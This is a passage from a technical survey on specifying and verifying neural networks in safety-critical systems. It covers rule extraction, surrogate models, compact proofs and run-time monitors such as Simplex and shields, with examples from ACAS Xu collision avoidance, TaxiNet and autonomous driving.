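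Gopinath and colleagues tested this on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using 384,221 inputs. One rule about the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs for which the network's advice was "clear of conflict", and the solver proved a stricter version of the rule within 5 minutes. But pilots and air-traffic systems have no information about the fifth layer. To get assumptions about the flight itself, the researchers had to go back to individual inputs. They used 5,532 of the inputs covered by the layer rule, about 5%, and proved 3,600 properties derived from them.

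They also fitted a simple range to each flight quantity. Under one of the resulting contracts, the network outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, at an angle of about 96 to 144 degrees from the aircraft's heading, and the aircraft's own speed is between 414 and 507 feet per second. An engineer can read this easily, and domain experts validated such properties. However, the contract fixes the intruder's speed at 300 feet per second and its relative heading at −2.83 radians. No real intruder would match both values exactly, so the contract would almost never apply. Some of the ranges also came from patterns that the solver had failed to prove in 12 hours, so those ranges need a separate check.

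The inner-layer rules can shorten other proofs. To prove that assumption A implies guarantee B, the solver proves that A implies the rule and that the rule implies B. In 2019 this cut one ACAS Xu proof from 31 minutes to 7. Current verifiers solve the standard ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each, so the saving would now matter only for harder networks.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents the method as a finished tool, which can also use conditions on the size of a neuron's value. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. This rule is about the last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, so it does little more than restate that the value for 5 was high and the others were lower. A rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier, covered about 16% of the 2s in the training data. For this rule, the solver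 had ruled out only six of the nine wrong answers after 20 minutes. When a proof fails, the tool narrows the rule, down to a single image if necessary, so even a successful proof may cover very little.

Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. Their rule for correct answers had no exceptions in the training data, but CLIP was right on only 67% of the test images that satisfied it. The published percentages imply a test set with 100 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so CLIP was also right on 67% of all test images and the rule predicted nothing. A simpler explanation for the rule's perfect fit to the training data is chance. Each image produces 263,168 values in the layer they examined, and with so many values and only a few hundred training images, a decision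 tree can find some pattern that fits. Gopinath and colleagues nonetheless think the rules show potential.

### Surrogates that replace the network

A surrogate, a simpler model built to behave like the network, can also replace the network in the finished system, so a proof about the surrogate is enough.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that turns a neural controller into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons. A tree trained only on the network's own runs makes small mistakes that lead to states the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system, records what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the examples so far.

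VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total expected reward if action a is taken in state s and the network chooses every action after that. The weight of s is the difference between Q for the network's action and Q for the worst action. In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes won every point, as the network did. Without the weights, the tree needed 7,967 nodes.

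Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Pong, so they attempted a full proof on a simplified version in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. A 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. They added one rule at the top of the tree and proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers 40 time steps, but it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within that time, so the same argument can be repeated indefinitely.

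The original network did not fail from the position that defeated the tree, so the counterexample and the later proof apply only to the tree. The network may have undiscovered faults of its own, but these don't matter to an engineer who deploys the tree.

Trees are easy to verify but not always easy to read. A 3-node tree could balance a pole on a moving cart, but a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can look up the rules behind any single decision of a VIPER tree but can't work through a deep tree by hand. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so some of this complexity is avoidable.

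VIPER has a more serious limit for systems like TaxiNet, because it replaced only the choice of action and left perception without a specification. The Pong network worked from images, but the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, which other software had extracted from the images.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract Python code instead of trees. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. MIPS looks for the smallest network that does a task with perfect test accuracy, simplifies its weights, and records its internal states. For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. This turned the network into a lookup table, and MIPS then searched for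 the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. If c and d are the next two digits and b is the carry, the program it found is:

output = b XOR c XOR d,

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

This is ordinary addition with a carry. Michaud and colleagues then set up a proof by hand in the verification language Dafny, showing that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers far more inputs than anyone had tested on the network, but it applies only to the program.

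MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark excludes tasks that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the result measures extraction alone. Seven of the 32 programs only repeat the current item or an earlier one, and MIPS failed to extract a program that keeps track of the largest number so far. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 tasks from examples but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Language models have since become much better at writing code, so this comparison is now only of historical interest.

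MIPS works when the network's internal states fall into clean clusters that stand for bits or whole numbers. It fails when noise blurs the clusters or when the network stores information as a continuous quantity. These failures are more relevant to engineering than the successes, because a network that estimates position from a camera image works with continuous quantities throughout. A method for such networks would have to extract something other than a lookup table.

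### Surrogates that describe the network

If the network stays in the system, a proof about the surrogate applies to it only as far as the two agree. Suppose an engineer has proved that a surrogate's position estimate S is always within 1.5 metres of the true position p. If the network's estimate N is always within 0.5 metres of S, then

|N − p| ≤ |N − S| + |S − p| ≤ 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 metres.

The 0.5 bound on the gap between the surrogate and the network is hard to prove, because it has to hold for every input in the operating domain, which means analysing the network itself with a verifier. Measuring the gap on sample inputs is much easier, but then the guarantee for the network is only statistical. If the output is a yes or a no, there is no small gap to allow for, and the proof about the surrogate doesn't apply to the network on any input where the two disagree.

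Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) found in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that agreement on samples can be very misleading. They studied recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of characters, and tried to describe each network by a finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a fixed move from each state for each character. They used L*, a 1987 algorithm that builds an automaton from answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language, and running the network answers it. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, for a string that it gets wrong.

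Nobody has a practical way to answer equivalence queries exactly for a network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answers. They divide the network's internal states into a few regions and treat each region as a state of a cruder automaton. When the cruder automaton and the proposed one disagree about a string, they run the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise they split a region and compare again.

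The method works well for networks that have learned a simple language. In 36 of 54 tests with small random languages, it recovered exactly the language behind the training data. But in another test, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network.

The method was most informative in a case where it failed to extract a usable description. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A random search found no errors in 400 seconds. The method had still not produced a usable automaton after 400 seconds. The largest one had 134 states and close to random accuracy on the training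 strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to describe.

Each counterexample from this method is certain, because the researchers ran the network on it. An engineer can therefore use extraction to refute a proposed specification even when the extracted automaton is too inaccurate to serve as a specification itself.

### Compact proofs

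*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to choose which cases a proof can skip. The proof then accounts for everything the explanation leaves out, so if the explanation is wrong, the proven bound on the model's performance is weak but still true.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small single-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each of the four numbers receives a weight, called attention, and contributes to the output in proportion to it. The researchers found that larger numbers receive exponentially more attention, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as a number one smaller. If the input is 11, 11, 11, 12, the 12 receives about 53%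 of the attention and the three 11s share the rest. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, so 12 gets the highest score and is returned. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof consists of a general theorem and a calculation. The theorem establishes that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this type, returns a number no higher than that network's true accuracy. The calculation runs the program on one network's weights, so the number of operations the program performs measures the proof's length.

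The most direct program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the remaining numbers are all equal, it is also right when they are a mixture of those values, so the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order. It takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the direct program and still proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

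The proof can go further by considering only two numbers at a time. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so it can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
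| Two numbers at a time, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The averaging step in the last row reduces a loss of precision that also occurs in interval arithmetic, where bounding two quantities separately ignores the variable they share. Before bounding the two parts, Gross and colleagues move the shared variable's average effect from one to the other. This avoids much of the loss because the remaining effect is small. In this case, knowing which quantities hardly vary doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

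Unexplained errors are much harder to handle. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The product's main component, which depends only on the size of the number, is about 620 times as large as the next one. Each matrix is close to a simple form, with a small remainder that looks like noise. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

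The problem would grow with depth. In a chain of 100 calculations, each of which can change the result by 1%, independent random errors typically add up to about 10%. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 170%. A proof has to allow for 170% unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for the cancellation, because the remainders have no structure to describe. They suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case proofs here and argue about typical cases instead.

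A proven accuracy of 95% is an average over all inputs, so it isn't yet a contract. But the proof works by showing that particular inputs give the right answer and counting them, and that list of inputs could serve as a contract's assumption. The proof is less impressive as a way to measure accuracy, because by the sampling formula used for perception contracts, about 34,500 random inputs would establish accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 99.9% confidence.

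At present, compact proofs are more useful for testing explanations. Researchers usually test an explanation by removing the parts of the network that shouldn't matter if it is correct, then checking that performance stays the same. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of that effect. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple form in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to test any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was produced, because an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof.

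Gross and colleagues' networks lack the layers that a full-size transformer has between attention steps. Their main experiments used inputs of four numbers, the longest for which the proof by checking every input was feasible. A language model has many layers in which unexplained errors could build up.

### Specifications in human concepts

All these methods need inputs that somebody can describe, such as flight quantities, characters or whole numbers. For camera images, engineers would like to write rules about wheels or traffic lights. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) proposes a specification language for such rules, called Con_spec. Its basic statement is that one concept is more strongly present in an image than another. For example, an engineer can require that whenever a classifier chooses "truck", the concept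 "wheels" is stronger than "ears".

To give such a statement a precise meaning, they use CLIP. CLIP converts both images and text into lists of numbers, or vectors, and its training makes the vector for an image point in nearly the same direction as the vector for its caption. The strength of "wheels" in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector z and a vector w for "wheels", which is the average over several captions that mention wheels. With e as the vector for "ears", the requirement is

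z·w / (|z||w|) > z·e / (|z||e|).

The length |z| cancels, which leaves z·(w/|w| − e/|e|) > 0. This is a linear inequality in z, the kind of condition that verifiers handle best.

The classifier under test has its own internal vectors, which differ from CLIP's. Mangal and colleagues used training images to fit a linear map that takes the classifier's vector f to Mf + d, which is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The requirement then becomes a linear inequality in f, so the verifier doesn't need to analyse the pixels, only the last stage of the classifier, which turns f into a class. They demonstrated this on a classifier for ten kinds of object, using images that already had labels for attributes such as wheels.

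This makes it possible to state a property that has no formula in terms of pixels, and to check it in a network too large for ordinary verification. But verification requires choosing a set of vectors f to cover. If the set is large, it will include vectors that no image produces, and the verifier may report violations that could never happen. If it contains only the vectors of test images, the check is a form of testing. The linear map is also an approximation, and the proof would have to account for its error, just as it would for the gap between a network and its surrogate.

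The specification also depends on which images CLIP scores highly for "wheels". Mangal and colleagues checked statistically that CLIP's concepts match human ones, but CLIP is itself a learned component without a specification. If it scores round hay bales highly too, an image of a field of hay bales satisfies the condition, and a proof based on that condition will apply to the image as if it showed wheels.

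## Enforcing limits around the component at run time

All the methods so far depend on establishing facts about the network. Some engineers would rather not rest safety on those facts, so they put conventional code between the network and the rest of the system, and design it so that the combination meets a specification whatever the network does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority instead of verifying the controller.

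The main attraction is that the proof covers only the conventional code. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when the controller changes. The controller can even be a person, for whom no specification exists. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

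### Clamping

Clamping forces an output into a fixed range. For a range from −1 to 1, the code is

max(−1, min(1, u)).

This leaves u unchanged when it lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The contract has no assumption and guarantees that the output stays within that range.

The guarantee is weak because the range doesn't depend on the situation. If engineers clamped TaxiNet's position estimate to within 8 metres of the centre line, it could still place the aircraft 8 metres to the right when it was really 8 metres to the left. In the earlier lane example, where d′ = d − ŷ/2 and the car must stay within 2 metres of the centre, an estimate of −1 is harmless at the centre but takes the car out of its lane at d = 2. The only fixed range that is safe at both edges contains only zero, which would prevent the car from ever steering.

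*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds an output layer that enforces stated relations between inputs and outputs. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated the standard safety properties, and all 36 provably satisfied them once the layer was added. The layer guarantees only the properties that someone has written down.

### A monitor and a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture, pioneered by Lui Sha, has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Certified Control*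 (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore needs a recoverable set, which contains only states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which shrinks this set by the furthest the state can move in one time step and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

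Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the network can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², then by the next check the car could be 2 metres closer and moving at 20.3 m/s, and would need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback controller when the gap falls below about 43.2 metres.

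The contract assumes that the car starts in the recoverable set, that the model of the car is right, and that the monitor has the true gap and speed. It guarantees that the car never hits the obstacle, and it assumes nothing about the network.

How much performance the system loses depends on how precisely engineers know the recoverable set. If the road might be wet and they can rely on only 2.5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so the fallback takes over almost twice as early on dry roads too. The method in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by computing the set during operation for the current conditions and switching between several fallback controllers.

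In the traditional design, the fallback controller also keeps control permanently, so a single false alarm can end the mission. The TaxiNet monitor, which stops the aircraft, has the same drawback. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the network take over again and retrains it after it has proposed an unsafe command.

Another drawback is that the fallback controller must be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The monitor always holds a backup plan that it has already checked, and it accepts a new command only if another plan, starting from the resulting state, also passes the check. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the networks sometimes gave unsafe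 commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

### Shields

A shield blocks only unsafe actions and lets the network choose among the rest, whereas a Simplex monitor takes control away from the network entirely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the network a list of safe actions before each choice or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. It can also prevent the network from carrying out any unsafe action during training.

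Engineers compute a shield from an explicit model of the system. They start with all the states that satisfy the safety property and delete any state in which every action could lead outside the set. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so they repeat the step until nothing changes. The remaining states form an invariant, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside it. The "safe commands" listed earlier for the taxiing model are such a shield.

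The contract assumes that the model is correct, that the shield receives the true state, and that the system starts inside the invariant. It guarantees that the system stays there. The system must start inside because, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains, no strategy can ensure safety from a state outside the largest such invariant.

A shield interferes less than a Simplex monitor, but it takes more computation because the number of states grows quickly. When outcomes are partly random, forbidding every risky action may also leave the network with no allowed action. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) instead blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available, and calculates the risks just before each decision. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a tool on small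 grid worlds, including one where an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The agent's minimum distance from the lava depends on whether the risk limit is 0.01 or 0.001.

Such a limit applies to each action, so the risk can build up over a run. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise leads back to the same safe state. A shield with a limit of 0.01 would allow it every time, and 100 repetitions would end in disaster with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

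For continuous commands such as steering angles, a safety filter replaces the network's command with the closest safe one. Hobbs and colleagues praise the newer filters as smooth and minimally invasive. Jäger and colleagues object that filters require optimisation during operation and introduce chattering (rapid switching back and forth).

### Networks backed by a lookup table

The fallback can also be a table of correct answers. ACAS Xu was designed around lookup tables that score every advisory in each encounter. Researchers trained networks to replace the tables because they need about 4 gigabytes, more memory than current avionics computers have. The tables are part of the standard, so these networks have a complete specification, which TaxiNet lacks.

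*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses the networks only where they provably agree with the tables. The inputs are divided into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network can give only advisories that the table gives for that box. A fast relaxation tool made a first pass in about 15 minutes, and two exact solvers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. Where the proof failed, the system keeps the original table entries. During operation, a check module finds the current box and uses its table entries if the system kept them, and the network otherwise.

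Under the resulting contract, the advisory at every point in every box is one that the table allows there. The demonstration covered only encounters with no vertical separation and one fixed speed for each aircraft. It used 304,000 boxes, and covering all speeds would have taken about 37 million.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to simplified, open-source versions of two collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored each point where the network was wrong. The networks were right at 99.65% of points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. Each network and its stored points together took up 4.76 MiB for turns and 222.83 MiB for climbs and descents. The guarantee holds only at grid points, so the system rounds each real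 encounter to the nearest one.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB of a full table, but their simplified tables have far fewer entries. The hybrid returns only an advisory, so a plain array with one byte per grid point could provide the same output in about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the larger hybrid to about 20 MiB and acknowledge that a production version would be much bigger.

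A network may not be necessary. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed the full tables for horizontal manoeuvres without errors in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. A binary decision diagram tests one bit of the input at a time and stores identical parts of the decision only once. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders, so for now they work only with one intruder.

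Boniol and colleagues also tested five of the original networks. These matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the right advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where the aircraft had to turn. Researchers had originally verified the ten standard safety properties on only some of the networks, and four of the ten were false for at least one table. An output layer that enforced the properties everywhere would therefore make the system disagree with its reference tables.

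### Monitors that need perception

Simplex monitors and shields need the true state as input, but TaxiNet's network is there to estimate that state. A monitor that uses the network's estimate will inherit its errors, and avoiding this requires a separate perception system.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own perception needs three properties that it can't have together: it should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is real danger, and catch real danger across a wide range of conditions. Their example is a monitor that uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, in falling snow. It will stop for snowflakes if it brakes for every nearby reflection, but it may miss a motorcycle if it ignores scattered ones. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is likely to be too complex to verify.

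One response is to give the monitor an easier task. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a monitor that detects whether an obstacle is present without identifying it. Its conventional LiDAR algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the monitor would detect any obstacle at least 0.9 metres high within 40 metres. The car in the braking example would then have to drive a little slower than 20 m/s.

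This contract assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. It also causes unnecessary stops, because the monitor can only order a full stop and does so even for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. Bansal and colleagues reduce these stops by letting the monitor use lane boundaries from a network to decide which obstacles matter. They prove that the car stays safe if only obstacle detection fails, but they give no guarantee if lane detection fails. They compare relying on lane detection to assuming that the brakes work, but brakes come with a specification, and a lane detector may not deserve the same trust, given LaneNet's mistakes. In their test system, one network also detects both obstacles and lanes from the same sensors, so fog could affect both at once.

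### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose a different solution, based on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In certified control, the main system must send the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can select readings but can't invent them.

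In their LiDAR example, the main system removes the reflections that it attributes to snow and submits the rest. Each remaining reading is physical evidence that the straight line from the sensor to the point of reflection is clear. The monitor makes three checks:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane ahead.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are below a fixed size.

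If all three hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the main system mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes its points, the evidence has a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way, and rejected them when the main system had wrongly filtered out the cables.

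The monitor has 32 lines of code, proved correct by hand, while the main system has 2,162. This comparison somewhat favors the monitor, since two general-purpose libraries make up all but 98 of the main system's lines. But a main system with neural networks would be far larger, and the monitor would stay the same size.

The contract assumes that the sensors, brakes and steering work, and assumes nothing about the main perception system. Its guarantee doesn't cover thin poles, and the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. The car can also stop unnecessarily if a fault keeps the main system from producing a good certificate for a safe action. The larger limitation is that somebody has to work out what would count as evidence. Unlike a LiDAR reading, a camera pixel doesn't directly show that a path is clear. Jackson and colleagues designed certificates for camera-based lane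 detection too, but had not yet verified the code that checks them. A single network that turns images straight into steering commands might not produce any usable evidence.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A monitor can also work with an uncertain estimate if the size of the possible error is known. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to replace the estimated state with a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then restricts actions based on the whole set, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

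Miao and colleagues correct the estimate before it reaches the controller. A perception contract M gives the permitted estimates for each true state, but a moving car doesn't know its true state. They therefore use the preimage of the contract,

M⁻¹(ŷ) = {x : ŷ ∈ M(x)},

which contains every true state that could have led to the estimate ŷ. For example, if estimates of the gap to the car in front can be wrong by up to 5 metres, an estimate of 30 metres means a true gap of 25 to 35 metres. The controller then acts as if the gap were 25 metres, the riskiest possibility.

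The safety proof has two main conditions. First, the network must conform to the contract, so that the preimage contains the true state. Second, any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition holds for gaps, because braking that is hard enough for a 25-metre gap is also hard enough for a 35-metre gap. It is harder to satisfy for lane position. A car at the left edge of its lane and a car at the right edge need opposite steering, so no ranking of the two by risk meets the condition.

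Miao and colleagues found the exact preimage too complex to calculate. They instead used about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates to train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers rather than one. The correction therefore relies on a second learned component.

They tested it in 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with Yolo and LaneNet it crashed or left its lane in 45, all in bad weather. The correction restored safety in 33 of these, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

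They traced the other 12 failures to true states outside the preimage, which contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. Safety also depended on the controller. With the same perception and correction, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6.

### Reaching the fallback in time

Every design that does more than limit the output needs a safe fallback that the system can reach in time. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that the vehicle starts in a set of states where a safe action always exists and leads back into the set. The hybrid collision-avoidance designs meet the fallback requirement most easily, because a table entry is available as quickly as the network's output.

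A vehicle's safe fallback depends on the situation. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop. A hovering quadcopter can move and take another measurement, as it did in the landing experiment by Sun and colleagues whenever the set of possible landing-pad positions was too large. Stopping is more dangerous on a motorway, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight.

Even a good fallback fails if it starts too late. The F-16 was descending at more than 900 feet per second, so a monitor that reacted a few seconds later could not have saved it. When no fallback is fast enough, safety again depends on what engineers can establish about the network.

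## Can the conditions under which a specification holds be stated and recognised?

Whatever engineers establish about a network holds only under an assumption, for example that the aircraft is on a certain taxiway in daylight. Engineers have to state that assumption precisely enough for a proof or a test, and the system has to detect when it stops being true. Stating the assumption is easy for a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, but not for a network that takes camera images. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, write that there is no established method for mathematically modelling the range of real images a system might encounter.

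Researchers disagree about what to do instead. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) object that other teams replace the camera with approximations tested only on samples. They argue that engineers should model how the camera forms an image.

### Geometric camera models

The simplest such model is the pinhole camera. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 20 pixels from the centre when it is 1,000 metres ahead and 40 pixels when it is 500 metres ahead. If the scene contains only runway edges, an engineer can therefore calculate the image for every position of the aircraft.

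Santa Cruz and Shoukry used this to verify a simulated landing. They rewrote the camera model as a neural network with hand-chosen weights. A ReLU network can't divide by Z exactly, so they described the aircraft's position by the pixel coordinates of the runway's end points. For each pixel, 68 neurons compute whether a runway edge crosses it. Joining this network to the learned controller gives a single network from position to command, which an ordinary verifier can check. The verifier took 76 seconds on average for each small region of positions, so all 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours. The images were 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, and showed only the runway's edges. They acknowledge that the method can't handle image noise.

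Santa Cruz and Shoukry's next system, described in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023), used a real event camera, which registers changes in brightness. They pointed it at a model runway 20 centimetres wide with other objects around it. For each region of positions, a filter keeps only the pixels where the runway could appear and checks whether they form lines at the right angles. Their theorem limits the position error to 4Lδ, where δ is the size of the regions and L limits how far the position can change when the runway's pixel coordinates change.

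The theorem's two assumptions about clutter are that nothing else in view looks like a runway and that nothing else affects the pixels close to the runway. A parallel taxiway might violate the first assumption, and a vehicle on the runway might violate the second. But people can understand these conditions and an airport can partly control them, which is an improvement on an assumption about all possible images.

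### Learned image generators

Tyre marks and worn paint can't be described by a formula as simple as the one for a straight edge. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate runway images for a small taxiing system. The network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two free numbers that represent other variation, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall. They trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from the same 200 metres of one runway and reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

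The combined generator and taxiing network has only four inputs. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

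The proof covers every image the generator can produce and no others. To measure how closely the generator matches its training images, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image it could produce to each one, at the same position and heading. In the worst case, the edge line was at a slightly different angle. This is good evidence that the generator reproduces its training images, but it isn't evidence about a wet runway or the next 200 metres of the same runway. The set of images covered also depends on judgement, because the researchers excluded extreme values of the free numbers, which often gave images with visible flaws.

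A Lipschitz bound could account for a small gap between real and generated images. If every real image is within distance d of a generated one, the proof only has to allow for an extra error of Kd, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. But the bound d would have to hold for every image the camera takes in service, and measurements on training images can't establish that.

### Bounds on rendered scenes

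Engineers can also build a three-dimensional model of a real place from photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes made of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that a program fits to the photographs. Given a range of camera positions and angles, the method uses CROWN to bound the colour of every pixel.

A small camera movement can change which blob is in front. If the method sorts the blobs by distance, it has to allow for many possible orders, and the bounds become loose. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs and work out how much each one hides the other. In a scene with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on one pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, while the highest value in sampled images was 0.574.

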